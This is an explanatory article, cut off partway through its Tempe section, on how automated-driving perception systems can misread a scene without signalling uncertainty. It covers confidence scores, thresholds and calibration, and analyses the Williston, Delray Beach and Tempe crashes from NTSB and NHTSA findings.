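# Confident misperception in automated-driving crashes

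## How a driving system can be wrong without being unsure

An automated driving system steers, accelerates and brakes a car based on data about the road from its sensors and software. Its perception system turns raw sensor signals into a list of objects, each with a position, a speed and a label such as "vehicle" or "pedestrian". Every perception system makes mistakes. One common proposal for handling them is to have the software measure its own uncertainty and slow the car when that uncertainty rises, but this works only if the measured uncertainty rises when the system makes a mistake.

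A confident misperception is a wrong reading of the scene that a driving system acts on without reporting raised uncertainty, a warning or a fault. "Confident" here describes the numbers and messages the software puts out, not a state of mind. As far as the published record shows, none of these signs appeared in a number of crashes since 2016. Near Williston, Florida, a Tesla drove under a trailer crossing the highway. In Tempe, Arizona, an Uber test car killed a woman walking a bicycle across the road. Other Teslas ran into stopped emergency vehicles, and in San Francisco a driverless car misread its own collision with a pedestrian.

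Much of the public evidence comes from two US federal agencies. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents, determines their probable cause and issues recommendations. It does not assign blame and cannot enforce its recommendations. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets vehicle safety standards, investigates suspected defects and can seek recalls.

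### From sensor to brake

The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* on the Tempe crash describes how Uber's test system would have handled a cyclist riding ahead of the car in the next lane. A lidar on the roof measured distance by timing reflected laser pulses, out to more than 100 metres. Eight radars did the same with radio waves, out to 180 metres, and ten cameras supplied images. At this stage, the system would have represented the cyclist only as a cluster of laser returns, a radar echo and a patch of pixels.

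Detection groups those signals into one object. Classification then labels the object, and in Uber's system the label could be vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or, for anything unknown, "other". Tracking links the detections over time to give the object's heading and speed. To predict the object's path, the software assigned it a goal based on its label (a bicycle in a travel lane was expected to keep moving along that lane) and combined that goal with the tracking history to generate several possible trajectories. If one of them crossed the car's path, the planner changed the car's motion or began an emergency manoeuvre.

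In a driving system built as a chain of steps, each step passes only a summary to the next. The planner works from objects and predicted paths, so it cannot use information that detection or classification has dropped.

### Scores and thresholds

Doubt enters the chain as a number. For every object it reports, a detector gives a box around the object, a label and a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1. Many networks compute that score with the softmax formula. The network first produces a raw score z_k for each possible label k, and then

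p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Softmax exponentiates each raw score and divides it by the total, so the results are all positive and add up to 1. Suppose the labels are "vehicle", "pedestrian" and "background", with raw scores of 6, 1 and 0. Softmax turns these into 0.99, 0.007 and 0.002. Raw scores of −4, −9 and −10 give the same result, because only the differences between them matter. A softmax score near 1 therefore means that one label's raw score was much higher than the others. The evidence for that label may still be weak, and the right label may be missing from the list.

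A detector produces many boxes for each image, most of them worthless. Developers therefore set a confidence threshold. The software keeps the boxes that score above it and discards the others (*Object criticality for safer navigation*, 2024). Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, write this rule as D(c) = {R ∈ D : p(R) > c}, where D is the set of candidate boxes, p(R) is the score of box R and c is the threshold.

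Now suppose a trailer is across the road, and the detector's training images included few trailers seen from the side. For simplicity, there are only two labels, and the raw scores are 3.5 for "background" and 0 for "vehicle". Softmax converts these to a vehicle score of 1/(1 + e^3.5), or about 0.03. That is below the threshold of 0.5, so the system discards the box. The planner receives an empty list, just as it would if the road were clear.

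No later stage of the system has the 0.03. A missed detection has no confidence score, as Lane (2025) points out in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*. In *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space*, Riedlinger, Maag and Gottschalk (2025) attribute this to training, because the usual methods teach a detector to score the boxes it reports but not to estimate the probability that the space between them is free. The car then treats space with no detected object as safe.

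Lowering the threshold to 0.02 would keep the trailer, along with every shadow, sign and bridge that also scores above 0.02. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, measured this tradeoff with a standard camera detector. They set the threshold separately for each condition so that the detector missed no more than 20% of the objects. The detector then produced between 1.6 and 6.2 false detections per image in fog, rain, snow and sand, and between 43 and 117 on a second set of images, taken at night. A threshold tuned on clear days missed 28% to 36% of objects after dark. A false box in one image need not cause false braking, since tracking can filter out boxes that vanish in the next frame, but a planner could do little with a hundred of them at a time.

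Detectors can still miss pedestrians when the threshold is lowered. Feifel and colleagues trained 44 pedestrian detectors and ran them at a threshold of 0.01. Seven still missed at least one near, clearly visible pedestrian in the test images. They missed at most one person in 348, but gave that person no usable score at any setting the researchers tried.

### Calibration and the single case

Engineers call a detector calibrated when its confidence scores match how often it is right. In Lane's example, ten outputs each score 0.7 and seven are correct, so the calibration is perfect. If a perfectly calibrated detector reports 1,000 objects with a score of 0.99 each, it will still be wrong about ten of them, and those ten will have the same score as the rest.

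A detector's confidence can also be accurate on average but too high in some conditions. Suppose a detector reports 1,000 vehicles, each with a confidence of 0.95. Of the 900 reports it makes in daylight, 882 are correct, but of the 100 it makes at dusk, only 68 are. Overall, 95% are correct, which matches the stated confidence, even though nearly a third of the dusk reports are false. Lane notes that overconfidence in one group and underconfidence in another can cancel out in this way.

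Real networks are often not well calibrated even on average. The common training objective rewards a high probability for the true label but does little to make the other probabilities accurate, so models tend towards extreme scores and overconfidence, according to Riedlinger and colleagues. However, Lane also cites evidence that some recent network designs are among the best calibrated. Better calibration would make the scores of reported objects more useful to a monitor, but it would not help in the case of the trailer.

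### Four routes to a confident misperception

The system never registered the trailer as an object. Something similar seems to have happened at Williston, where the NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) found no record that the car's automation had identified the truck.

In a misclassification, the system detects an object but gives it the wrong label, and if that label persists, it can lead the system to mispredict how the object will move. Uber's software generally assumed that a vehicle in a travel lane would follow the lane, so if it labeled a pedestrian "vehicle" for several seconds, it could predict a path along the road when she was walking across it. If the confidence score is high and the label stays the same from frame to frame, the error can't be detected from either.

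A system can also keep changing an object's label while treating each new label as certain. The documented case is the Tempe crash. Uber's software stopped using an object's tracking history to predict its path whenever the label changed, and it treated anything labelled "other" as stationary. After each change, it predicted the object's path as if the object had just appeared. A person reading the log would see the repeated changes as clear evidence of doubt, but a monitor that reads one score at a time could miss them.

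A later rule can also set aside a correct detection. Uber's planner ignored a static object of unknown type unless it lay directly on the car's path. The 2015 Tesla Model S had automatic emergency braking (AEB), which brakes without driver input when it predicts an imminent collision. According to the NTSB, if the camera detected an object but could not classify it as a vehicle, AEB would act only if the radar detected the object too. Sensor-agreement rules like this one exist because braking hard for nothing is itself dangerous. Strictly speaking, these are failures in how the system uses a detection, not failures of perception, but the car still drives on as if the road were clear, and no warning sounds.

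### Who acts on an alarm

A confidence monitor checks the perception system's own uncertainty while the system is running and triggers a fallback when that uncertainty is high. A fallback is a cautious action, such as slowing, stopping or handing control to a person. Standards bodies use the word more narrowly. Connected Automated Driving's *Dynamic driving task fallback*, a glossary entry, describes it as a response to a system failure that affects driving or, for some systems, to an exit from the operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds and conditions for which a system is designed. Both kinds of fallback need a trigger, and a confident misperception on an ordinary road does not provide one.

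The level of automation determines who the fallback is. The engineering body SAE International defines six levels, from 0 to 5. A Level 2 system, such as Tesla's Autopilot at Williston, steers and controls speed, and the fallback is a human who must watch the road at all times. *Levels of automation*, from the carmakers' trade association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, requires the driver to be ready to take over "with or without warning", so by design the driver must catch a trailer that the software misses. This arrangement has a well-known weakness, because people are poor at monitoring automation and at tasks that call for passive vigilance, according to research cited in NTSB's Williston report.

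In a driverless car, the system is its own fallback. BSI, the British standards body, notes that an automated vehicle must itself bring the trip to a safe end if it cannot complete it, and SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) includes crash avoidance among the system's own functions from Level 3 upwards. The software that missed an object must therefore also respond to the miss. Uber's Tempe car was an intermediate case, since it performed the whole driving task but relied on a human operator in emergencies requiring braking harder than 7 m/s².

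### How late an alarm can come

An alarm helps only if there is still room to stop. A car that brakes from speed v with constant deceleration a takes a time v/a to stop, at an average speed of v/2, so it covers v²/2a. Before the brakes bite it travels a further v·t, where t is the reaction time of the driver or the software. The full stopping distance is

d = v·t + v²/2a

If the car would reach the obstacle in T seconds at its present speed, the distance left is v·T. Setting this equal to d and dividing by v gives the alarm deadline, the latest moment before impact at which braking could still stop the car in time:

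T = t + v/2a

The table applies the formula to a stationary obstacle, using the 7 m/s² deceleration that Uber's software allowed. The 0.4-second delay for automatic braking is the processing time that Feifel and colleagues assume. The 1.5-second delay for a human is an illustrative value for an attentive driver.

| Speed | Braking distance v²/2a | Deadline, automatic braking | Deadline, human driver |
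|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 9 m | 1.2 s | 2.3 s |
| 45 mph | 29 m | 1.8 s | 2.9 s |
| 65 mph | 60 m | 2.5 s | 3.6 s |
| 75 mph | 80 m | 2.8 s | 3.9 s |

These figures depend heavily on the road surface. Feifel and colleagues consider a slippery road, where friction limits deceleration to about 2.9 m/s². At 30 km/h, they add 12 metres of braking, 4 metres travelled during the processing delay, a 2-metre margin and 4 metres from the rear axle to the front of the car. They use the total, 22 metres, to decide which pedestrians count as near. On the same surface, the automatic deadline at 65 mph would be more than five seconds.

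Any delay that designers build in counts as reaction time. To guard against false alarms, Uber's system held back emergency braking for one second while it checked that the hazard was real. This delay alone moved the deadline one second earlier.

An alarm that misses the deadline can still be useful. At 45 mph, braking half a second too late leaves the car 10 metres too little room to stop, so it hits the obstacle at about 27 mph instead of 45. If the obstacle is crossing the road, slowing the car may also give it time to move out of the way.

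### What crash records can show

Nearly every new car in the United States carries an event data recorder, a device that saves a few seconds of data around a crash. NHTSA's rule of December 2024 covers seven quantities that recorders sample before impact, none of which concerns perception: speed, throttle and braking, and, where the maker chooses to record them, engine speed, anti-lock braking, stability control and steering. The rule lengthens the recording from five seconds to 20 and raises the sampling rate from two to ten samples a second. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026) phases in the change between September 2028 and September 2031. The higher rate will help investigators determine when braking began relative to the alarm deadline, which is hard with readings half a second apart. Safety advocates and insurers had also asked for data on driver assistance and automated driving.

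Investigators depend on the manufacturer's logs to learn what the software reported. The Tesla in the Williston crash had no regulated event data recorder. Tesla gave NTSB 53 variables and the text of 42 error messages from the car's control unit, covering the 42 hours before the crash. Only Tesla's proprietary software could read the data, and NTSB concluded that nobody could analyse or verify such data without the manufacturer's involvement. The camera images investigators recovered came from an unrelated event. Uber supplied more data after the Tempe crash, including each change of label and predicted path, and reported no sensor or system failure on the trip to NTSB. The published timeline lists labels without confidence scores.

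So "confident" is mostly an inference from the lack of recorded uncertainty, which has several possible explanations. The detector may have produced no candidate box, scored the object at 0.03 and dropped it, or scored it at 0.45 and still dropped it. It may even have computed a high uncertainty that no one logged. A confidence monitor with access to discarded boxes might have caught the object at 0.45 but would have been unlikely to catch it at 0.03, yet the crash record would look the same. In 2017 the NTSB recommended that the Department of Transportation define the data needed to understand crashes of automated vehicles. The recommendation specifies the vehicle's control status and the frequency and duration of control actions, but does not mention confidence scores.

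## Williston 2016 and Delray Beach 2019: trucks crossing the road

On the afternoon of 7 May 2016, a truck heading west on US Highway 27A near Williston, Florida, turned left across the two eastbound lanes. A 2015 Tesla Model S was coming the other way at 74 mph, 9 mph over the speed limit, with Autopilot steering and controlling the speed. The car hit the right side of the trailer and went underneath. The trailer sheared off the roof and killed the driver. According to the NTSB, the airbags did not deploy on impact with the trailer, most likely because the car had lost so little speed. They deployed 8.4 seconds later, when the car hit a utility pole.

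### The last two minutes at Williston

Autopilot combined Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, which held the speed the driver had set and slowed for a vehicle ahead, with Autosteer, which kept the car in its lane. The NTSB reconstructed the end of the trip from data in the car's control unit.

| Time before impact | Recorded event |
|---|---|
| 6.2 min | Driver switches on Autosteer |
| 1 min 51 s | Driver raises the cruise speed to 74 mph, his last input |
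| 1 min 35 s | From here on, cruise control detects no vehicle ahead |
| 9.7 s | Motor torque starts to fall as the car heads downhill |
| 0 s | First fault codes appear, with no earlier braking, change of steering or collision warning |

Investigators found no record that the automation had identified the truck, either as a moving hazard or as a stationary object. If the software had detected the truck as a vehicle ahead, the detection would probably have appeared in the log, because the recorded variables included the distance to a lead vehicle. Cruise control had detected a lead vehicle seven times earlier in the trip. Forward collision warning, which alerts the driver to a likely crash, and automatic emergency braking (AEB) were both switched on, but neither activated.

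The car's warnings during the trip were about keeping the driver's hands on the wheel. Autopilot ran for 37 of the trip's 41 minutes, during which the car detected his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds. The display showed a warning to hold the wheel seven times, and a chime followed six of those warnings. The warnings never escalated to the second, louder chime.

The log recorded the software's conclusions but none of the signals behind them, so it does not show whether the camera software missed the trailer entirely or scored it too low, or whether the car discarded a radar echo. Investigators recovered no images of the crash that could settle either question.

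### Why the software missed the truck

Tesla first explained the crash publicly in a blog post on 30 June 2016. The company wrote that neither Autopilot nor the driver had noticed the trailer's white side "against a brightly lit sky" (Berg, 2016, *White Trailer Proved Invisible to Tesla's Autonomous System*). It added that the trailer's high ride height and its position across the road had let the car pass beneath it (Shelley, 2016, *Death in Tesla using autopilot function*).

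Within days Tesla added the radar to its explanation. In a statement published in Electrek's *Tesla elaborates on Autopilot’s automatic emergency braking capacity over Mobileye’s system*, the company said that since January 2016 Autopilot had braked for anything that interrupted the ground ahead, provided a consistent radar signal confirmed it. Tesla said the trailer at Williston would have looked much like an overhead sign to the radar, so the car did not brake. By late July Tesla was less definite, telling US Senate staff that it was considering two theories, according to Fortune's *Tesla Is Mulling Over a Pair of Theories to Explain Autopilot Crash* (2016). Either the camera and radar had both failed to detect the trailer, or the radar had detected it and the software had discounted the signal. CBS News reported Tesla's explanation for the second theory, that the computer may "tune out"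 overhead structures such as bridges.

Glare does not explain the miss. NTSB placed the sun high in the sky behind the car, and a witness said that glare was not a problem. Tesla's explanation is possible, because a white surface in full sun can be hard to separate from a bright sky, but the slope of the road makes it less likely. The car was heading down a grade of about 2.15% that began about 345 metres before the intersection. If the grade was even, the camera sat 1.4 metres above the road and the trailer was 4.1 metres tall, then the top of the trailer stayed below the camera's eye level until the car was about 125 metres away, or 3.8 seconds from impact. Until then, the background would have been mostly ground or trees. This is a rough estimate that nobody can check without the images.

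When NHTSA (2017) closed its investigation of the crash, it gave a different explanation, based on how the sensors worked. The car's camera system used the EyeQ3, a chip from the supplier Mobileye, which identified vehicles based on a large set of images of the rears of vehicles. NHTSA wrote that the side of a trailer "would not be a 'true' target" for it. A trailer seen from the side is a long blank panel with daylight underneath. It is wider than the lane and lacks the tail lights and low bumper of a car seen from behind, so a detector trained only on rears is unlikely to score it highly as a vehicle.

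The radar had a similar limit, because its designers had built it for vehicles moving in the same direction as the Tesla. Automotive radar measures how fast an object moves towards or away from the sensor. A trailer crossing at roughly a right angle has almost no motion of its own in that direction, so the radar measures about the same closing speed for it as for a sign, a bridge or any other fixed object. Software that ignores fixed objects to avoid braking at every sign will tend to ignore the trailer too.

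Mobileye's account agreed with NHTSA's. Its spokesman told Electrek that AEB at the time meant avoiding rear-end collisions and that the company's systems would detect vehicles turning across the path starting in 2018.

The explanations from Tesla and NHTSA can both be true, because the car had two ways to trigger the brakes. The first depended on recognising a vehicle, and the training images explain why that would fail with the side of a trailer. The second could respond to an object in the path that the camera had detected but could not classify. For the second to fail too, either the camera must have missed the trailer or the radar must have failed to confirm it. Tesla's remarks about the sky and the overhead sign concern the second.

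Track tests support NHTSA's side of the account. Forkenbrock, Snyder and colleagues (2017), in *A Test Track Evaluation of Tesla Model S and Mercedes C300*, drove a 2015 Model S at a realistic dummy car. With cruise control on, the Tesla avoided the dummy in 47 of 48 trials in which it was ahead in the same lane. In another 15 trials, at test speeds of up to 35 mph, the dummy crossed or turned across the Tesla's path on a collision course. The Tesla gave no warning and hit the dummy in all 15. None of these trials involved a white trailer, so the system could fail with crossing traffic without one. The team ran each crossing condition only once, but the consistent result leaves little doubt that the system lacked the capability to handle crossing traffic.

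The Mercedes the team tested alongside it did little better. It sounded a warning in four crossing trials, at most 0.87 seconds before impact, and never braked. To stop in time from 35 mph, a car must already be braking hard 1.1 seconds before impact. NHTSA had also asked a dozen carmakers and several suppliers about crossing collisions, and none said its AEB systems up to the 2016 model year were designed to brake in such collisions.

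The rear-image explanation is therefore the better supported of the two, though the evidence comes from the system's design and from tests, not from the car itself. Which explanation is right also affects what a measure of uncertainty could have done. If the light made the trailer hard to see, the detector's score for it might have wavered as the light and viewing angle changed, whereas a detector that had never learned the sides of trailers could have given it a low score throughout.

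### Requiring camera and radar to agree

In the Model S, AEB started only if the camera and radar both detected the object. This rule reduces false braking because a shadow that looks like an obstacle on camera usually returns no radar echo, and a metal sign that returns a strong echo usually doesn't look like an obstacle in the lane. But it also prevents AEB from starting when either sensor misses a real obstacle.

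To estimate the size of the tradeoff, suppose each sensor wrongly reports an obstacle in 1 of every 1,000 harmless scenes and misses 5% of real obstacles, and that the two sensors' errors are independent. These numbers are only illustrative.

| Rule | False braking in harmless scenes | Real obstacles missed |
|---|---|---|
| Brake if both sensors report | 0.001² = 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 − 0.95² = 9.75% |
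| Brake if either sensor reports | 1 − 0.999² ≈ 1 in 500 | 0.05² = 0.25% |

Requiring both sensors to agree cuts false braking 2,000-fold compared with the either-sensor rule, but it misses 39 times as many real obstacles. This could have been a sensible choice for a manufacturer in 2016, because the driver was supposed to be watching and braking hard for nothing on a highway can cause a crash behind the car. A research project quoted by NHTSA gave the risk of "undesirable false activation" as one reason braking for crossing traffic was unlikely to be available soon.

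When the sensors disagree, at least one of them is wrong, but the rule doesn't use that information. It has only two outcomes, braking or not braking, and it treats a report from one of the two sensors the same as no report. The car then continues at the set speed, which is Autopilot's default. A different design could have responded to a disagreement with something milder than full braking, such as a chime or a gentle reduction in speed, so that a false alarm would do less harm.

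Whether that would have helped at Williston depends on which of Tesla's two theories is right. If both sensors missed the trailer, there was no conflict to detect. The table is too optimistic about this case, since sensors that were both designed for traffic ahead in the same lane will tend to fail together. If the radar detected the trailer but the software filtered out the echo as an overhead sign, the conflict existed only before filtering. A monitor that compared the filtered outputs would have found that both showed a clear road. To catch the trailer, it would have needed the raw radar echoes, which would also have included those from real signs and bridges along the route.

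### How late an alarm could have come

A car travelling at 74 mph, or 33 metres per second, and braking at 7 m/s² needs 78 metres to stop, a distance it would cover in 2.4 seconds at its original speed. If the software takes 0.4 seconds to react, the alarm must come at least 2.8 seconds before the car would otherwise hit the obstacle for automatic braking to stop it in time. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react would need the alarm at least 3.9 seconds before.

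NHTSA concluded that the truck should have been visible to the driver for at least seven seconds. An alarm up to four seconds after the truck came into view would therefore have left enough room for automatic braking, and one up to three seconds after would have left enough for an attentive driver. NTSB calculated 10.4 seconds of visibility by dividing the distance from the crest of the hill by the car's speed.

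Both figures measure how long the truck was in sight, but for part of that time it was not yet an obstacle. The witness saw the Tesla come over the crest before the truck began its turn. Trucks often wait in turn lanes on such roads, and a system that braked for each one would be useless. An alarm is warranted once the truck starts to enter the car's lane, or once its movement makes clear that it will. Nobody knows when that was, because someone moved the truck the next day and the engine's computer no longer had the data. The time to react was probably shorter than seven seconds, but the Tesla driver had time to see the turn develop, and the NTSB concluded that either driver could have prevented the crash.

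With an automatic alarm two seconds before impact, the car would not have stopped in time, but it would have slowed to about 42 mph by the time it reached the trailer.

### Delray Beach, before sunrise

A very similar crash happened on 1 March 2019 in Delray Beach, Florida. A truck leaving a farm rolled past a stop sign and began to cross US Highway 441, and a 2018 Tesla Model 3 hit the side of its trailer at 69 mph. The trailer again took off the roof, and the driver died. NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* (2020) gives the time as 6:17 a.m., 27 minutes before sunrise, so the trailer could not have blended into a brightly lit sky. The weather was clear, and the trailer had reflective tape along its lower edge.

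The bright sky cannot explain both crashes. NHTSA's finding about the EyeQ3 does not directly apply to the Model 3, which ran Tesla's own vision software. Mobileye had ended its work with Tesla in 2016, when its chairman told Reuters that Autopilot was not designed to handle every crash situation safely, as Fortune (2016) reported. Both cars required camera and radar to agree, and neither car's design covered crossing traffic. Tesla told NTSB that the Model 3's collision warning and AEB were not meant to activate for crossing traffic or to prevent crashes at high speed.

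The driver turned on cruise control 12.3 seconds before impact and Autosteer 2.4 seconds later. The car detected no hands on the wheel for the last 7.7 seconds. It gave no reminder because, at 69 mph, the first one was due only after about 25 seconds, or nearly half a mile.

Tesla gave NTSB more detail about perception than it had after Williston. It said that the car's vision software "did not consistently detect and track" the truck, and that no camera detection ever matched the radar data. "Not consistently" suggests that the software detected the truck in some frames and lost it in others. Such flickering would leave traces that do not appear in the published evidence from Williston. Tracks would start and end within a fraction of a second. The truck's confidence score might have hovered around the threshold, for example at 0.55 in one frame and 0.45 in the next. Whenever the camera did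 detect the truck, the sensors would have disagreed, because the radar data did not match.

Trackers commonly require several detections before they accept an object as real, so they can easily miss an object that is detected only intermittently. Suppose a detector finds a truck in 40% of frames, each frame independent of the others. If the tracker requires five detections in a row, any given run of five frames has a 0.4⁵, or 1%, chance of meeting the requirement. If it requires only three detections in ten frames, the chance is 83%. But a shadow that produces a false box in 10% of frames would pass this looser test 7% of the time, compared with 1 in 100,000 for the stricter one. Real frames are less independent than this, since whatever hides a truck in one frame usually hides it in the next, but the tradeoff remains. It would also apply to a monitor that checked for intermittent detections.

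Tesla's description does not show how much of this a monitor could have used, because it omits the number of frames in which the camera detected the truck, the scores and the time of the first detection. NTSB received about six seconds of forward video, still images from all eight cameras and the car's logs, but its published account has no frame-by-frame list of detected objects. If the first detection came one second before impact, the flicker would have been real but too late for a monitor to use.

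There was less time to react than at Williston. Farm security camera footage shows another car passing in front of the truck about four seconds before the crash, and the truck starting across only after that. NTSB estimated the truck's speed at 11 mph. The Tesla struck the trailer just behind its midpoint, about 13 metres from the front of the truck. At a steady 11 mph, the truck's front bumper would have entered the Tesla's lane about three seconds before impact.

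| | Williston | Delray Beach |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 74 mph | 69 mph |
| Braking distance at 7 m/s² | 78 m | 68 m |
| Deadline, automatic braking | 2.8 s | 2.6 s |
| Deadline, human driver | 3.9 s | 3.7 s |
| Warning time available | Truck visible for at least 7 s | Truck starts to cross about 4 s before impact |

Automatic braking had about 1.4 seconds to recognise that the truck was crossing, or 0.4 seconds if it was triggered only once the truck was in the lane. A driver relying on an alarm would have had about 0.3 seconds to spare, or none if the alarm was triggered only once the truck entered the lane. A driver watching the road could have reacted earlier by noticing that the truck was not stopping at the sign. The NTSB judged that an attentive driver would have seen the truck in time to take evasive action.

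In another fatal crash, in July 2023, a 2023 Tesla Model Y struck the side of a tractor-trailer that was turning across a rural highway in Warrenton, Virginia. NHTSA's brief account in *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) states that the car was travelling at highway speed and concludes that an attentive driver would have seen the trailer in time to avoid it. It doesn't give the exact speed or describe what the cameras detected. Tesla had by then removed radar from new Model Ys, so radar data overriding the cameras can't have caused the crash. The crash adds little else about perception, but it shows that a Tesla on Autopilot could still drive into the side of a trailer seven years after Williston.

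### Two views of responsibility

NHTSA opened a defect investigation, PE16-007, into 43,781 Teslas seven weeks after the Williston crash, and closed it in January 2017 without identifying a defect. The agency reasoned that the system had worked as designed. It found that the car's automatic emergency braking was as good as others on the market, that crossing collisions were outside the braking system's expected capabilities, and that Autopilot required the driver's full attention at all times. The agency noted that a distraction of seven seconds or more was "uncommon, but foreseeable", and that foreseeable misuse can amount to a defect under US law. However, it accepted that Tesla had considered such misuse during development and had taken adequate steps against it.

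NHTSA also reported that the rate of crashes with airbag deployment fell by almost 40% after Tesla installed Autosteer. That comparison covered all miles driven before and after installation, whether or not Autopilot was on, so it is weak evidence of how safe Autopilot was in use. The agency added that closing the case did not rule out a defect.

NTSB agreed that the automation "was not designed to, and did not, identify the truck", but it drew a different conclusion from this. It gave the probable cause as the truck driver's failure to yield and the car driver's overreliance on the automation. It also named Autopilot's design as a contributing factor, because the car let its driver stop paying attention for long periods and use the system in ways that Tesla's manual warned against. NTSB considered a sensor that detects a hand on the wheel a poor way to tell whether a driver is looking at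 the road.

Board member Christopher Hart was more critical in a separate statement. He wrote that the manual told owners to use Autopilot only on highways and limited-access roads, but that few owners read the manual and that US-27A is arguably a highway.

The agencies disagree about what it means for a Level 2 system to have limits. Tesla told NTSB, during an investigation of another crash, that such limits do not apply to Level 2 systems because the driver decides where to use them. The company said Autopilot was safe on both divided and undivided roads as long as the driver stayed attentive. This position follows from the definition of Level 2. Its weakness is that it depends on an attentive driver, and in both Florida crashes the driver did not stay attentive.

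NTSB's criticism went further after Delray Beach. The contributing factors it listed included Tesla's failure to restrict Autopilot to suitable roads and NHTSA's failure to develop a way to check that manufacturers impose such restrictions. NHTSA had replied to the original recommendation that it had no current plans to develop such a check and would act if it found a defect trend.

In December 2023, after discussions with NHTSA, Tesla recalled all its models with any version of Autopilot. In 2024 NHTSA wrote that Teslas on Autopilot had shown a pattern of frontal crashes that attentive drivers would have avoided, and that this had "appropriately resulted in a safety defect finding". It described Tesla as an industry outlier for combining weak driver monitoring with a system that would operate almost anywhere. The defect was in how the car kept its driver engaged, and neither agency's findings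 treated the failure to detect a crossing trailer as a defect in itself.

The 2017 closure seems to have described the technology accurately, since no competitor's car was designed to brake for the truck either, but NTSB's judgement of the risk has held up better. A manufacturer that knows its system cannot detect crossing trucks, and that drivers will sometimes look away, can predict a crash like Williston, though not where or when it will happen.

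### Checking the road instead of the scene

Tesla's manual listed the conditions for which the company had designed Autopilot, which together form its operational design domain. Autopilot was for limited-access highways with clear lane markings and no cross traffic, not for city streets, sharp curves or bad weather with poor visibility. Vehicles enter and leave these highways by ramps and don't cross them, so a system that cannot detect crossing trucks should never encounter one there.

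Neither Florida road qualified, because both US-27A and US 441 had intersections and private driveways. On US 441, the NTSB counted 34 side roads and driveways in the five miles around the crash site. Drivers could still use Autopilot on both roads because the software required only adequate lane markings.

The Model S at Williston already had the information it needed to block Autopilot based on the type of road. It identified the road from GPS, a commercial map and the speed signs its camera read, and used the result to cap the cruise speed. According to NTSB, the software had classed the undivided road where the driver began his trip as "non-preferred" and limited him to 5 mph over the speed limit. It classed US-27A as "preferred", apparently because the road had a median, and would have let him set the cruise control to 90 mph. After the crash, Tesla also used the road class to adjust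 the timing of its hands-on-wheel reminders, but still did not use it to block Autopilot.

A road-type check would have needed one more rule, to refuse Autosteer unless the map shows a limited-access road. The check does not depend on the perception system, so its result is the same whether the camera software classifies the truck with low confidence, misclassifies it with high confidence or fails to detect it. It would also have acted early, refusing Autosteer when the driver switched it on. That was more than six minutes before impact at Williston and 9.9 seconds before impact at Delray Beach. In both crashes, the last moment an automatic alarm could have helped was less than three seconds before impact.

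Refusing to engage Autopilot would not have stopped the trucks or made AEB better at detecting them. The benefit would have come from the driver, who has to look at the road when he is steering. That benefit would have been smaller if the check had left cruise control available, since cruise control alone lets a driver take his foot off the pedals. The check also has a drawback much like that of false alarms. The Delray Beach driver took US 441 to work every day, and a road-type check would have refused him Autopilot on every trip, though nearly all of them would have been uneventful. Maps can also be wrong or out of date.

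NTSB also pressed for vehicles to broadcast their position, speed and heading to each other by radio, a measure that does not rely on recognising a trailer. It cited a simulation in which such a system prevented 19% to 35% of crashes between vehicles on straight crossing paths. But the system works only if both vehicles have the equipment, and the rule NHTSA proposed in 2017 left out heavy trucks.

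A road-type check can exclude only the hazards that a road's design rules out. If Autopilot were restricted to limited-access highways, it would not encounter crossing trucks, but it could still encounter vehicles stopped in its lane.

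## Tempe 2018: the pedestrian whose label kept changing

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was walking a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona, more than 100 metres from the nearest crosswalk. A Volvo XC90 running Uber's test software approached in the right-hand lane at about 45 mph, hit her at 39 mph and killed her. The operator behind the wheel, who was there to take over in emergencies, spent most of the last six seconds before the crash looking down towards her phone.

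In Tempe, the car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, from about 107 metres away. The software tracked her position until the collision but never labelled her correctly or correctly predicted her path. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) lists the labels and predicted paths, based on data from Uber. By contrast, the published data from the cars in the Florida crashes contains few records of the trucks they hit.

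Darkness does not explain this, because lidar and radar supply their own signal and work at night. Investigators who went to the site at the same hour as the crash also found that a person could see much further than the dashboard video suggests. A police officer driving the same car spotted a colleague in dark clothes, standing with a bicycle near the median, from 194 metres away. The crash looks unavoidable on the video because Herzberg appears only about two seconds before impact.

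### The timeline

North Mill Avenue has two through lanes in that direction, and the car was in the right one. Herzberg came from the median on the car's left and crossed the start of two left-turn lanes, then the left through lane, before she reached the car's lane.

| Time before impact | Label and sensor | Predicted path | In the car's path? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Vehicle (radar) | None | No |
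| 5.2 s | Other (lidar) | Stationary | No |
| 4.2 s | Vehicle (lidar) | Stationary | No |
| 3.9 s | Vehicle (lidar) | Along the left through lane | No |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | Switches several times between vehicle and other (lidar) | Switches between stationary and along the left through lane | No |
| 2.6 s | Bicycle (lidar) | Stationary | No |
| 2.5 s | Bicycle (lidar) | Along the left through lane | No |
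| 1.5 s | Other, meaning unknown (lidar) | Stationary | Partly |
| 1.2 s | Bicycle (lidar) | Along the car's own lane | Fully; software recognises an emergency |
| 0.2 s | Bicycle (lidar) | Along the car's own lane | Fully; alert sounds and software plans to slow gradually |

The table lists only changes, so each entry holds until the next one. The label "pedestrian" never appears, and the timeline does not attribute any label to a camera. The car held between 44 and 45 mph until about two seconds before impact, then slowed a little because its route turned right at the next junction. At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer to the right of the object, but 0.3 seconds later that plan no longer worked.

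### Why the software expected her to stand still

Each time the label changed, Uber's software dropped Herzberg's tracking history, the record of where it had detected her. Without it, the software could not calculate her speed or direction, so it usually predicted that she would stay where she was. This happened 4.2 seconds before impact, when the label changed from "other" to "vehicle", and again at 2.6 seconds, when it changed to "bicycle".

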